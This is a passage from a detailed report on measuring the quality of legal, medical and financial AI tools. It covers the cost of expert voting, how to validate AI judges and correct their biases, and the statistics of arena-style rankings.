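| 3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 14.2 |
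| 5 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 23.7 |
| 6 | 28.8 | 11.5 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 86.4 | 19.2 | 47.3 |

Certera's 55 models make 1,485 pairs, which would take one lawyer more than 47 hours to compare on a single task. Comparing the models in a ring, each with its two neighbours, would take less than two hours. The Bradley–Terry model can still rank all 55, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. If the order of the ring changes from task to task, most pairs are eventually compared. The ranking is less precise, however, because there are fewer votes to analyse.

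The times in the table depend on how much new text a lawyer reads for each vote. In JudgmentBench, each lawyer saw three answers in three pairs, so every answer appeared twice and the second reading was presumably faster. A ring also shows each answer twice if one lawyer judges the whole ring. If each lawyer gets isolated pairs instead, every vote involves two unfamiliar answers and will probably take longer than 1.92 minutes. If one lawyer judges every pair, the same answers come up more often and votes will probably be faster, so the real break-even point may be somewhat above six systems.

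The comparison also leaves out the time needed to write the rubrics. JudgmentBench used rubrics that Harvey already had. An organiser without existing rubrics would need experts to write 100 and other experts to check them before anyone scored an answer.

### Reading long documents properly

Some JudgmentBench tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, and the instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search them. This is sensible for a study of general quality, but less suitable for finding out whether a tool has missed a particular clause, because a lawyer who hasn't read the clause will not notice that the answer omits it.

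Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks include a 100-page agreement, and a careful lawyer reads at two minutes a page. Each agreement then takes 200 minutes to read, so five lawyers who each read all 20 need a total of 333 hours. At $125 an hour, that costs about $42,000, twice as much as all the voting.

The organiser can at least reduce reading time by having the same experts judge every pair for a task. Five lawyers who each judge all ten pairs read the agreement five times in total, whereas 50 lawyers casting one vote each would read it 50 times.

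It is cheaper for two lawyers to read the whole agreement and list the provisions that matter, with page numbers. The other three then check the answers against the list. This reduces the reading to 133 hours, or about $17,000. The list is in effect a short rubric, so all the voters will miss anything that the two readers overlooked.

Extra time seems to improve votes. In JudgmentBench, lawyers chose the better answer in 70.8% of the slower half of judgements and 64.9% of the faster half. The experiment didn't assign lawyers to work slowly or quickly, so part of the difference may come from the lawyers or the tasks. The difference was negligible for rubric scores.

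### Repeating the work when models change

Expert ratings go out of date quickly. Feng and colleagues collected theirs in June 2026, and by September OpenAI had a newer model than the one they tested. They describe the cost of repeatedly collecting ratings as a barrier to keeping such benchmarks current. Harvey runs its arena every month despite that cost. For an organiser with the budget above, a full round of 5,000 votes each month would cost $240,000 a year, even at $125 an hour.

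It is rarely necessary to repeat everything. The votes between unchanged systems remain valid, so a new system only has to meet some of the old ones:

- Comparing it with all five existing systems takes 2,500 votes, or 80 hours and $10,000.
- Comparing it with two of them takes 1,000 votes, or 32 hours and $4,000.
- Scoring it with existing rubrics takes 500 scores, or about 39 hours and $4,900.

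Rubrics compare better with expert voting in later rounds than in the first, because the organiser has already paid for them and can use them to grade new answers without other answers for comparison. The lists of important provisions also become more valuable with each round, since without them new lawyers would have to read the agreements themselves.

Reusing old votes is safe only if the old systems are unchanged. A vendor may update a product without giving it a new version number, as happens with OpenEvidence. The organiser should keep the original answers and regularly ask the product a few of the same questions again. If the new answers differ in substance, experts should vote on the product again. The organiser should also check whether changes in the law or in treatment guidelines affect the questions.

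Organisations that can't afford a round of expert voting for every release could start with the 20 questions where an error would do the most harm. A few hours of expert time is enough to see whether an update has made those answers worse. AI judges could reduce the cost further, but only if experts have confirmed that the AI verdicts are similar to their own.

### Using senior experts sparingly

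A partner at $1,000 an hour costs as much as eight lawyers at $125. JudgmentBench gives no sign that the most experienced lawyers cast better votes, so an organiser has no reason to pay the partner's rate for ordinary votes.

Senior people are more useful where one decision affects many judgements. Before JudgmentBench began, for example, a lawyer with over 30 years' experience compared several ways of producing better and worse answers and gave two rounds of feedback on how the answers should look. This advice shaped everything the other 51 lawyers saw. Senior experts are also the right people to set the threshold for a harmful answer, since they often deal with the consequences of serious mistakes.

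They can then review the difficult cases. The example with 100 tasks and five systems produces 500 answers. Suppose the less senior lawyers cast all the votes and mark 50 answers as possibly harmful. A partner who spends 15 minutes on each needs 12.5 hours. The partner should also spend 12.5 hours reviewing 50 answers drawn at random from the other 450, without knowing which group any answer came from. Writing the threshold takes another five hours, so the partner works 30 hours in total, at a cost of $30,000. Adding $20,000 for the votes brings the total to $50,000, less than a third of the cost of having partners cast every vote.

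The random sample is the only part of this plan that shows what the first group of lawyers missed, even though most of the answers in it will be fine. If the partner finds serious errors in 5 of the 50, then probably about 45 of all the unmarked answers have serious errors, and the organiser can't calculate a failure rate from the lawyers' marks alone.

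## Using AI judges to replace some expert votes

An AI judge can vote on thousands of pairs overnight for much less money than lawyers or other experts would charge. But in tests from 2026, some judges matched doctors on one task and were far off on another. An organiser therefore has to measure a judge's agreement with experts on the evaluation's own questions before relying on it, and experts have to keep labelling a random sample afterwards.

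### Testing a judge against expert votes

The organiser first collects expert votes on pairs of answers and splits the pairs into two halves. The organiser uses one half to choose a model as the judge and write its instructions, and sets the other half aside until both are final, because a judge whose prompt was tuned on one set of votes will match those votes better than new ones. The judge then receives each held-out pair with the same question and instructions the experts had. Software hides the systems' names, puts the answers in random order, records the judge's vote and compares it with the experts'.

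Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on the physicians' comparisons in Real-POCQi. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, each prompted to act as an expert US physician, voted on the same pairs and the same five qualities. The models saw no examples of physicians' votes and did minimal reasoning, so the results show how AI judges perform without tuning.

An AI judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. Physicians who rated the same pair in Real-POCQi came within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. A judge can hardly agree closely with individual physicians who agree so little with each other.

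An AI judge's measured agreement with experts can also depend on how agreement is defined. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 66% to 96% agreement between judges and experts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### Agreement in medicine

The three judges in Real-POCQi generally agreed with physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but they ordered the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Four systems make six pairs. If two rankings agree on C pairs and disagree on D, then

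tau = (C − D) / 6

so identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The reported figures are averages, apparently over the five qualities. Five qualities with six pairs each make 30 pairs, so the averages can be converted back into counts if there were no ties.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
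| Panel of all three | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

A judge that puts the right system first agrees on at least three of the six pairs, so its tau can't fall below zero. Because GPT-5.5 and the panel both have negative average taus, each must have put the wrong system first on at least one quality.

Four systems are too few to establish much more than that. With only 24 possible orders, a judge that ranked the systems at random would score 0.667 or higher one time in six. Reversing two adjacent systems lowers a judge's score by 0.333 even when experts rated them almost equally, as physicians did with Claude and Gemini on accuracy. The five qualities are also not independent tests, since the same physicians rated the same answers on all of them. Gemini's lead over Claude as a judge, three pairs in 30, therefore doesn't show that Gemini is the better judge.

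In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores for individual answers from earlier studies and had AI judges apply the same rubrics. They counted a judge as agreeing with the physicians if its score differed from theirs by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

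| Task | Best of three leading models | Its agreement with physicians | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Writing consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Explaining a diagnosis | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Deciding on treatment and next steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

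The table overstates how well AI judges would do in practice, because an organiser has to pick one before knowing which will do best. On explaining a diagnosis, Gemini matched the physicians, but Claude agreed with them 28% of the time and GPT-5 30%.

Training a judge worked better than prompting it. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, it then agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with each other. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. A hospital can run the tuned model on its own hardware, so patient records don't have to leave the hospital. But the model also learns its panel's scoring habits, so it will be lenient if the panel was.

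AI judges can agree with an expert panel more closely than other people do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an AI panel's scores for diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original experts' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. For safety, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.29. The second human panel scored only 30 cases, however. Because agreement varies with the quality being scored, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each one. It cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

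### Agreement in law and finance

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues compared how lawyers and AI judges ordered three quality levels on each of 30 tasks. The average rank correlation between the lawyers and GPT-5.4 was 0.375 for votes and 0.200 for rubric scores. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini correlated more strongly with the lawyers, at 0.611 for votes and 0.242 for rubric scores.

The smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, may have matched the lawyers partly because both responded to the length and layout of the answers rather than their quality. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the votes of the lawyers and of each model from surface features such as word count, headings and list items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

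Claude Opus 4.8, a newer judge, chose the answer that was meant to be better 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Its 89.0% doesn't measure how often it agreed with the lawyers, and a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored even higher. An earlier Claude model wrote all the answers, so Claude Opus 4.8 may apply a similar standard for "excellent".

Having an AI judge assess an answer in smaller parts can bring its evaluations closer to those of lawyers. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, split long legal answers into self-contained points for the judge to assess. The results correlated more closely with lawyers' evaluations than those of other automatic methods, and the lawyers also agreed more with each other.

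The evidence in finance is thinner, and all of it predates the current leading models:

- In *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, AI judges using expert-written rubrics agreed with experts on 72.9% of pairs. That was more than the experts agreed with each other, but the figure comes from a subset filtered for quality, which may have raised it.
- In *Fund2Persona* (2026), people and AI judges preferred the same piece of personalised financial advice 78.7% of the time. Only five of the 15 people worked in finance.
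- In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), eight experts rated investment reports, and GPT-5 came closer to their ratings than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

### Biases and the checks that expose them

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. GPT-5.5 showed it strongly in Real-POCQi, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured how much it changed a model's apparent failure rate. Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether models noticed the gap or answered confidently anyway. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 failed 14% of the time. With three other companies' models as judges, it failed 30% of the time and dropped from second place to third out of four.

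Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. Leniency can be corrected for by taking the difference between a judge's marks and other judges' marks on its own answers, then subtracting the same difference on other models' answers. This reduced GPT-5.5's advantage from 16 percentage points to 11, and with only 50 conversations, the remaining advantage could be due to chance. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference on the four tasks they checked for it. The simplest precaution is still to avoid using a model to judge systems from the same developer.

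Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer is shown first, or whichever is shown second. Random ordering stops it from favouring one system, but the affected votes are still wasted. The organiser can detect the bias by showing the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer is shown first both times in 10% of pairs, position decided those votes. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a study of questions about EU financial rules, avoids the problem by scoring each answer alone, but this method makes the judge easier to fool with answers written to exploit it. Repeatable verdicts also don't guarantee agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges that were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human raters.

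Length bias is harder to see because experts may share it. In Real-POCQi, physicians and AI judges agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. An organiser can test for this bias by repeating the JudgmentBench experiment with the AI judge, lengthening the weaker answer and counting how many votes change. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the AI judge relied more than medical experts did on another surface cue, overlap with the wording of the reference answer, and often missed errors elsewhere.

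An overconfident judge picks the right winner but exaggerates the margin. If 60% of physicians prefer A and 40% prefer B on every question, A's win difference is 20 points, but a judge that always votes with the majority would give A a difference of 100 points. All three judges in Real-POCQi gave more extreme win differences than the physicians. The judges' prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", which the physicians apparently did not get. Comparing the judge's margins and tie rates with the experts' on the held-out pairs exposes the problem.

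Adding judges doesn't reliably fix these problems. The panel in Real-POCQi did worse than two of its three members. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot answers, also found that extra judges do not necessarily add independent evidence. Its majority vote of eight judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

### What the judges do and what experts keep

One defensible arrangement is for AI judges to screen every answer and for experts to label a random sample, plus any answers the judges disagree on. For finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly recommends calibrating judges on human-rated examples and sending strong disagreements to experts instead of averaging them out.

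The random sample has to include answers that the judges unanimously approved. In Afrasyab's study, the stricter of two independent clinicians found 24 failures among 50 answers, including eight that all four AI judges had passed. The more lenient clinician found 15, including five that all four judges had passed. Experts who saw only the disputed cases would have missed a third of the failures by either clinician's standard.

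Unanimous votes by AI judges can also mislead. In *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared pairs of answers on which three AI judges had all preferred the same one. In half of the pairs, the judges preferred the answer from a model told to act as a doctor or nurse. On safety questions where the clinicians felt at least moderately confident, they chose the medical persona's answer 77.5% of the time. If the judges' preferences were also split about evenly on those questions, the clinicians disagreed with them on at least a quarter.

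AI judges can also disagree too often to save experts much work. In *FinRegQA-EU*, all three judges preferred the same answer on only 40.2% of 2,134 questions, so experts would have had to settle the other 1,276. An organiser can reduce this workload by sending experts only the disputes that could affect safety.

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If experts mark 2% of answers as harmful, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 98% of the time. The organiser should report the share of expert-identified failures that the judge also caught.

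### Correcting the judge's average

The organiser can also use the random sample to correct the judge's results, with a method called prediction-powered inference. They measure how far the judge's average differs from the experts' on the sample, then subtract that difference from the judge's average on everything else.

Suppose an organiser has 5,400 comparisons of tools A and B, with no ties. Experts vote on a random 400 and an AI judge votes on all of them. The judge prefers A in 64% of the 5,000 comparisons that experts didn't see. In the sample, it prefers A in 63% and the experts do so in 53%. The judge is 10 points too generous to A, so the corrected figure is

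64% − (63% − 53%) = 54%

Without the correction, the judge's 5,000 votes would give a precise but wrong estimate of 64%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that uncorrected judge scores produce false positives, meaning they show differences between systems where none exist.

The correction removes the bias on average, but whether it also saves expert votes depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula that simplifies to

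variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's average on the n comparisons without expert votes, m is the size of the expert sample, d is the share of comparisons on which the judge and experts disagree, and b is the judge's bias. If the judge and experts disagree on 25% of the sample, the standard error is 2.5 points. The 400 expert votes alone would give the same standard error, so the 5,000 AI votes add no precision. If they disagree on only 10%, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would take about 920 expert votes to match without the judge.

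In a close contest, a judge needs to agree with experts more than about 75% of the time before this basic method reduces the number of expert votes needed. Of the two agreement rates from finance, 72.9% is below that threshold and 78.7% is above it. A refined version gives the judge's votes a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are, so that in large samples the result is at least as precise as the expert votes alone. With 25% disagreement, the best weight in this example is about one half, and 400 expert votes combined with the judge's votes are as precise as about 520 expert votes alone. The 120 votes saved would cost about $480 from lawyers paid $125 an hour, or nearly $14,000 from bankers if each comparison took an hour.

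Disputed cases need separate treatment because they are not a random sample. Where experts review every case in a group, the organiser should use their votes for that group, correct the judge's average only for the remaining cases, and weight the two results by the number of cases in each.

The method also performs poorly with very few expert labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15, which is far too low for rare errors. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 15 has about a 74% chance of containing none.

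### When to test the judge again

The organiser should retest the judge against held-out expert votes whenever its model, settings or instructions change. To catch unannounced updates, the organiser should also rerun the judge on a fixed set of pairs every month and check whether many of its votes change.

An unchanged judge can also become less reliable when the task changes. A judge that could tell good answers from poor ones may fail to pick the better of two new systems that both write good answers, or may overrate a new system because of its style. The judge needs to be tested again for each new specialty, jurisdiction and type of document. It also needs retesting when treatment guidelines or the law change, since it may still rate outdated answers more highly.

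Between tests, the random sample provides an ongoing check on the judge. If its agreement with experts drops clearly below the level in the original test on any quality that matters to the decision, experts should take over those votes until the judge passes a new test. The 400 votes for a new test take about 13 hours at the JudgmentBench lawyers' median speed.

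## Turning votes into a ranking and counting the votes needed

Software can easily turn votes into scores, but it is harder to tell how much a gap between two scores means. Confirming a small gap takes about a thousand independent votes, and repeated votes from the same few experts are not independent. Scores also may not show how two models compare directly, which is the result a buyer most needs. In one of Harvey's monthly rounds, two models finished two points apart even though lawyers had preferred one of them in 57% of direct comparisons between the two.

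### From head-to-head results to scores

That round took place in September 2025, and de la Roche published the results for four unnamed models. Model D scored 1500, C 1469, A 1467 and B 1294. D's 31-point lead over C gives it an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)) = 54.5%

while lawyers actually preferred D 57.4% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for all six pairs.

| Pair | Score gap | Expected win rate | Observed win rate |
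|---|---|---|---|
| D over C | 31 | 54.5% | 57.4% |
| D over A | 33 | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| D over B | 206 | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| C over A | 2 | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| C over B | 175 | 73.3% | 70.3% |
| A over B | 173 | 73.0% | 79.3% |

The two worst predictions both involve A, which did better against B and worse against C than its score implies. These errors offset each other because, when every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores match each model's total wins across all its opponents, even if they are wrong about individual pairs. C's average win rate against its three opponents was 56.7% and A's was 56.0%, so their scores are almost equal.

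A score therefore depends on what else was compared. If Harvey had left B out, the other three results would put C about 26 points ahead of A, without any lawyer changing a vote. A firm choosing between C and A should give most weight to direct comparisons between the two.

A single scale also assumes that preferences are consistent. D beat C at odds of about 1.35 to 1, and C beat A at 1.34 to 1. Multiplying the odds implies that D should beat A about 64% of the time, but it won only 54%. De la Roche gives no vote counts, so the gap could be due to chance.

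Harvey's results put the models in a consistent order, since D beat all the others, C beat A and B, and A beat B. But preferences can be non-transitive, meaning that they run in a circle. Lawyers might prefer tool X to Y for its citations, Y to Z for its thoroughness and Z to X for its brevity. If each preferred tool wins 60% of the time, the ranking model gives all three the same score and predicts that every contest is even.

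Scores also leave out the margin of victory, and including it can change the order. In Real-POCQi, the comparison of OpenEvidence with three general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a win difference of +3.1 on completeness and Claude Opus 4.8 had −3.8. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, Gemini fell to 0.0 and Claude rose to +4.6. Second place therefore depended on the definition of a win, but all four figures are within the margin of error, so the swap doesn't show that Claude is better.

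### How many votes separate two systems

Suppose D's true win rate against C is the 54.5% that its score implies. To show that this differs from 50%, an organiser needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ²

decisive votes, where δ is the distance from 50%. The 1.96 in the brackets sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The variance of a single vote between evenly matched systems is 0.25. With δ = 0.045, n is about 970. For 90% power, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, replaces 1.96 with 2.63 in the final formula.

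| True win rate | Score gap | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 54.5% | 31 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 147 | 50 | 70 |

Halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Small differences are common. Lee found that 17.6% of Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes were within ten percentage points of an even split. A test that finds no significant difference in such a pair may have had too few votes, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good.

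Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full study needs about 731. But a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 70%. Setting δ to the smallest difference that would change the decision is safer. If a hospital would switch tools only if its doctors preferred the new one at least 60% of the time, it would need 200 to 260 votes.

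MedArena's 12 models form 66 pairs, so its 1,571 votes average about 24 a pair. With 24 votes, a direct comparison can reliably detect a difference between two models only if one wins nearly 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model improves on this by also using each model's results against all the others. If the 12 models are evenly matched and each pair has the same number of votes, the comparison of any two becomes about six times as informative, as if the pair had 143 direct votes, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 62%. This gain depends on the assumption that a single score describes each model, and that assumption failed for Harvey's models A and C.

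MedArena's ranking remains uncertain even with this gain. Wu and colleagues tested each model in their main table against the one ranked just below it. Of the nine differences, only GPT-4o's lead over the third-placed Perplexity model was statistically significant (p = 0.047). The top model's lead over GPT-4o had a p-value of 0.149. Even if all the models were equal, nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

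### Ties and rejected pairs

The figures above count only decisive votes, but experts often have no preference. On accuracy, the physicians in Real-POCQi preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40.3%. If the organiser drops the ties, OpenEvidence wins 75% of the time, a lead of 194 points. If each tie counts as half a win for both systems, its win rate is 65% and its lead is 109 points. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. Harvey's lawyers may declare no preference, but De la Roche's percentages add up to 100, and the post doesn't explain what happened to those votes.

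*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena has used the half-win method, which treats a draw as evidence that two models are close in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes, including draws, 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but they had little connection with how close the two models' ratings were.

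A tie about a routine drug dose may therefore mean only that both systems gave the right answer. A better method models ties as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that doing so significantly improves the fit to Arena votes. Feng and colleagues used an older version, the Davidson model, in an exploratory analysis. If two systems have strengths s and t, the chances of a win for the first, a win for the second and a tie are in the proportions s : t : ν√(st), where ν measures how readily voters declare ties. The decisive votes then determine the ratio of strengths.

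Votes that reject both answers need to be reported separately, because recording them as ties loses the information that both answers were bad. Their share of all votes doesn't measure either tool's failure rate, because a bad answer paired with a good one is recorded only as a loss. If tool A gives an unacceptable answer 10% of the time and tool B 20% of the time, independently, voters will reject both only 2% of the time. The figure will be higher if the tools fail on the same difficult questions.

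### Margins of error and repeated votes

Most arenas calculate margins of error by resampling, also called bootstrapping. For MedArena, a computer draws 1,571 votes at random from the original 1,571, so some votes appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the scores. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of a model's scores form that model's 95% confidence interval. LMArena has since replaced resampling with a formula, partly because the formula is faster.

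Arena has a rule for finding a model's best and worst possible rank. Applying it to the intervals in MedArena's main table puts each of the top two models in first or second place. The third-placed model could rank anywhere from third to eighth, and any of the models in fourth to eighth place could be third. A hospital can use this table to rule out the weakest models but not to order the middle ones.

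These intervals assume that each vote is independent. In practice, a lawyer who dislikes long answers will vote against them again and again, so her hundredth vote adds less information than another lawyer's first. Several votes on the same question also overlap, because an unusually bad answer will lose all of them. The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each expert casts m votes and the correlation between one expert's votes is ρ, then

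design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent votes.

In de la Roche's example of a round with 100 tasks, five lawyers would cast 500 votes on each pair of systems. Suppose C's 57.3% against A came from such a round and ρ is 0.05. Each lawyer would cast 100 votes on this pair, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95.

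| Who casts the 500 votes | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval for C's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lawyers, one vote each | 500 | 53% to 62% |
| 50 lawyers, 10 votes each | 345 | 52% to 63% |
| 5 lawyers, 100 votes each | 84 | 47% to 68% |

C's lead could be chance with five lawyers, but probably isn't with 50. More votes from the same five would not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeated AI ratings of one item are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ratings. The same limit in this example is 20 independent votes per lawyer, or 100 for all five.

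Using 50 lawyers need not add reading time. Each could take ten of the 100 tasks and judge every pair of systems on them, so five lawyers would still read each task's documents. The extra work is in recruiting and briefing the lawyers.

The size of ρ varies between studies. In JudgmentBench, where 51 lawyers cast about 30 votes each, Yang and colleagues allowed for clustering by lawyer when they measured agreement. Their interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be for independent votes, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.09. In Real-POCQi, the interval for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was nearly the same whether Feng and colleagues resampled questions or physicians. Each physician completed only about eight comparisons, which limited the effect of any one person's taste.

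Ignoring this correlation can make a result look significant when it isn't. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people each judge 20 pairs of texts. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of resamples when only the pairs were resampled, but the result was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the seven people. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling lawyers and then each lawyer's tasks, and other organisers could do the same.

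First place can depend on a few votes, even among many thousands, if the top two systems are nearly level. Huang and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the leader. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked in the forties. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Expert judging may partly explain this greater stability, but MT-bench also had only six models and carefully chosen questions. Before announcing a winner, an organiser should have a second expert check the few votes on which first place depends.

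### Adjusting for style

If voters favour bold text or long answers, the ranking will reward systems for using them. Style adjustment adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of A beating B become

(a − b) + β × (difference in style)

The computer estimates β and the models' strengths together from the votes. Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the time, and one with one standard deviation more lists would win about 40%. Length had no significant effect after adjusting for the other features.

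MedArena's scores with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, but the model in first place changed. The correlation was high despite this change because it mostly reflects the wide gap between the best and worst models. According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost the lead to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A supplementary table that omits Gemini 2.5 Pro shows GPT-4o taking the lead instead, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking going from 20 points ahead of it to 17 behind. The intervals are wide enough for either model to be ahead, so the adjustment doesn't establish a new winner.

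The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. If an answer is longer because it covers three more drug interactions, the adjustment may discount the votes it earns for that content as an effect of length. In JudgmentBench, the better answer was almost always the longer one, so no statistical adjustment could reliably separate the effect of quality from that of length.

Citations raise a similar problem. Feng and colleagues showed some physicians only the text of each answer and others the text with citations. OpenEvidence's win difference on verifiability was 26.2 points without citations and 59.7 with them. Being able to open a source is useful to a physician, so adjusting the results to remove the effect of citations would penalise a system for a real strength. But the physicians may also have rewarded citations without opening them, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether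 they did.

An organiser can safely adjust scores for features that could change without altering the advice, such as headings. Bold text is usually one of these features, but not when it marks a maximum dose. For length and citations, the organiser should publish scores both with and without the adjustment. Where possible, it should deal with style before voting, for example by showing all answers in the same format.

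### Error and legitimate disagreement among experts

Lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time (95% interval 61.8% to 70.7%), compared with 50% for guessing. They usually saw different versions of the answers, so this measures agreement about quality levels rather than identical texts. On average, a lawyer favoured the better level 66.9% of the time. If lawyers voted independently at that rate on every task, two of them would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases, not much more often than by guessing.

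The physicians in Real-POCQi seem to have agreed more, since two who rated the same pair were within one step of each other 74% to 77% of the time. But on a five-point scale, that much agreement can easily occur by chance. For example, if 40% of ratings are "about equal" and each direction gets 25% "somewhat better" and 5% "much better", two physicians who choose at random in those proportions will be within one step of each other 74% of the time.

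Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues describe the first four as "moderate to high", but by a common rule of thumb, 0.21 to 0.40 is only fair. Agreement on verifiability may have been so low because two-thirds of the physicians couldn't see an answer's citations when judging how easy it was to check. An average over hundreds of votes can still be precise when agreement is this low, but it poorly predicts what any one doctor will prefer.

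Low agreement doesn't show whether the experts made mistakes or held different, equally sound views. Their written reasons are often the best clue. One MedArena clinician wrote that a model had apparently cited a reference that did not exist, while another found an answer unwieldy and wanted a brief one. A librarian can quickly check the first complaint, but the second is a preference that another good doctor might not share.

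When two experts disagree, the organiser can ask a third to check whether either expert's reason rests on a factual mistake. If one does, the organiser should record the mistake and exclude that vote from the measure of preference; otherwise, both votes should stand. The third expert should also check a random sample of unanimous votes, because experts can all miss the same error.

### Rankings by specialty and jurisdiction

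Some disagreement among experts depends on the kind of work they do. If 65% of litigators prefer tool A and 65% of deal lawyers prefer tool B, a panel with equal numbers of each will split evenly. The overall ranking will show a tie, even though most of the voters could easily tell the two tools apart. Ranking the tools separately for each specialty solves this problem, but each ranking then has fewer votes. If a difference of a given size takes 970 votes to detect in the overall ranking, it also takes 970 votes to detect in each specialty's ranking.

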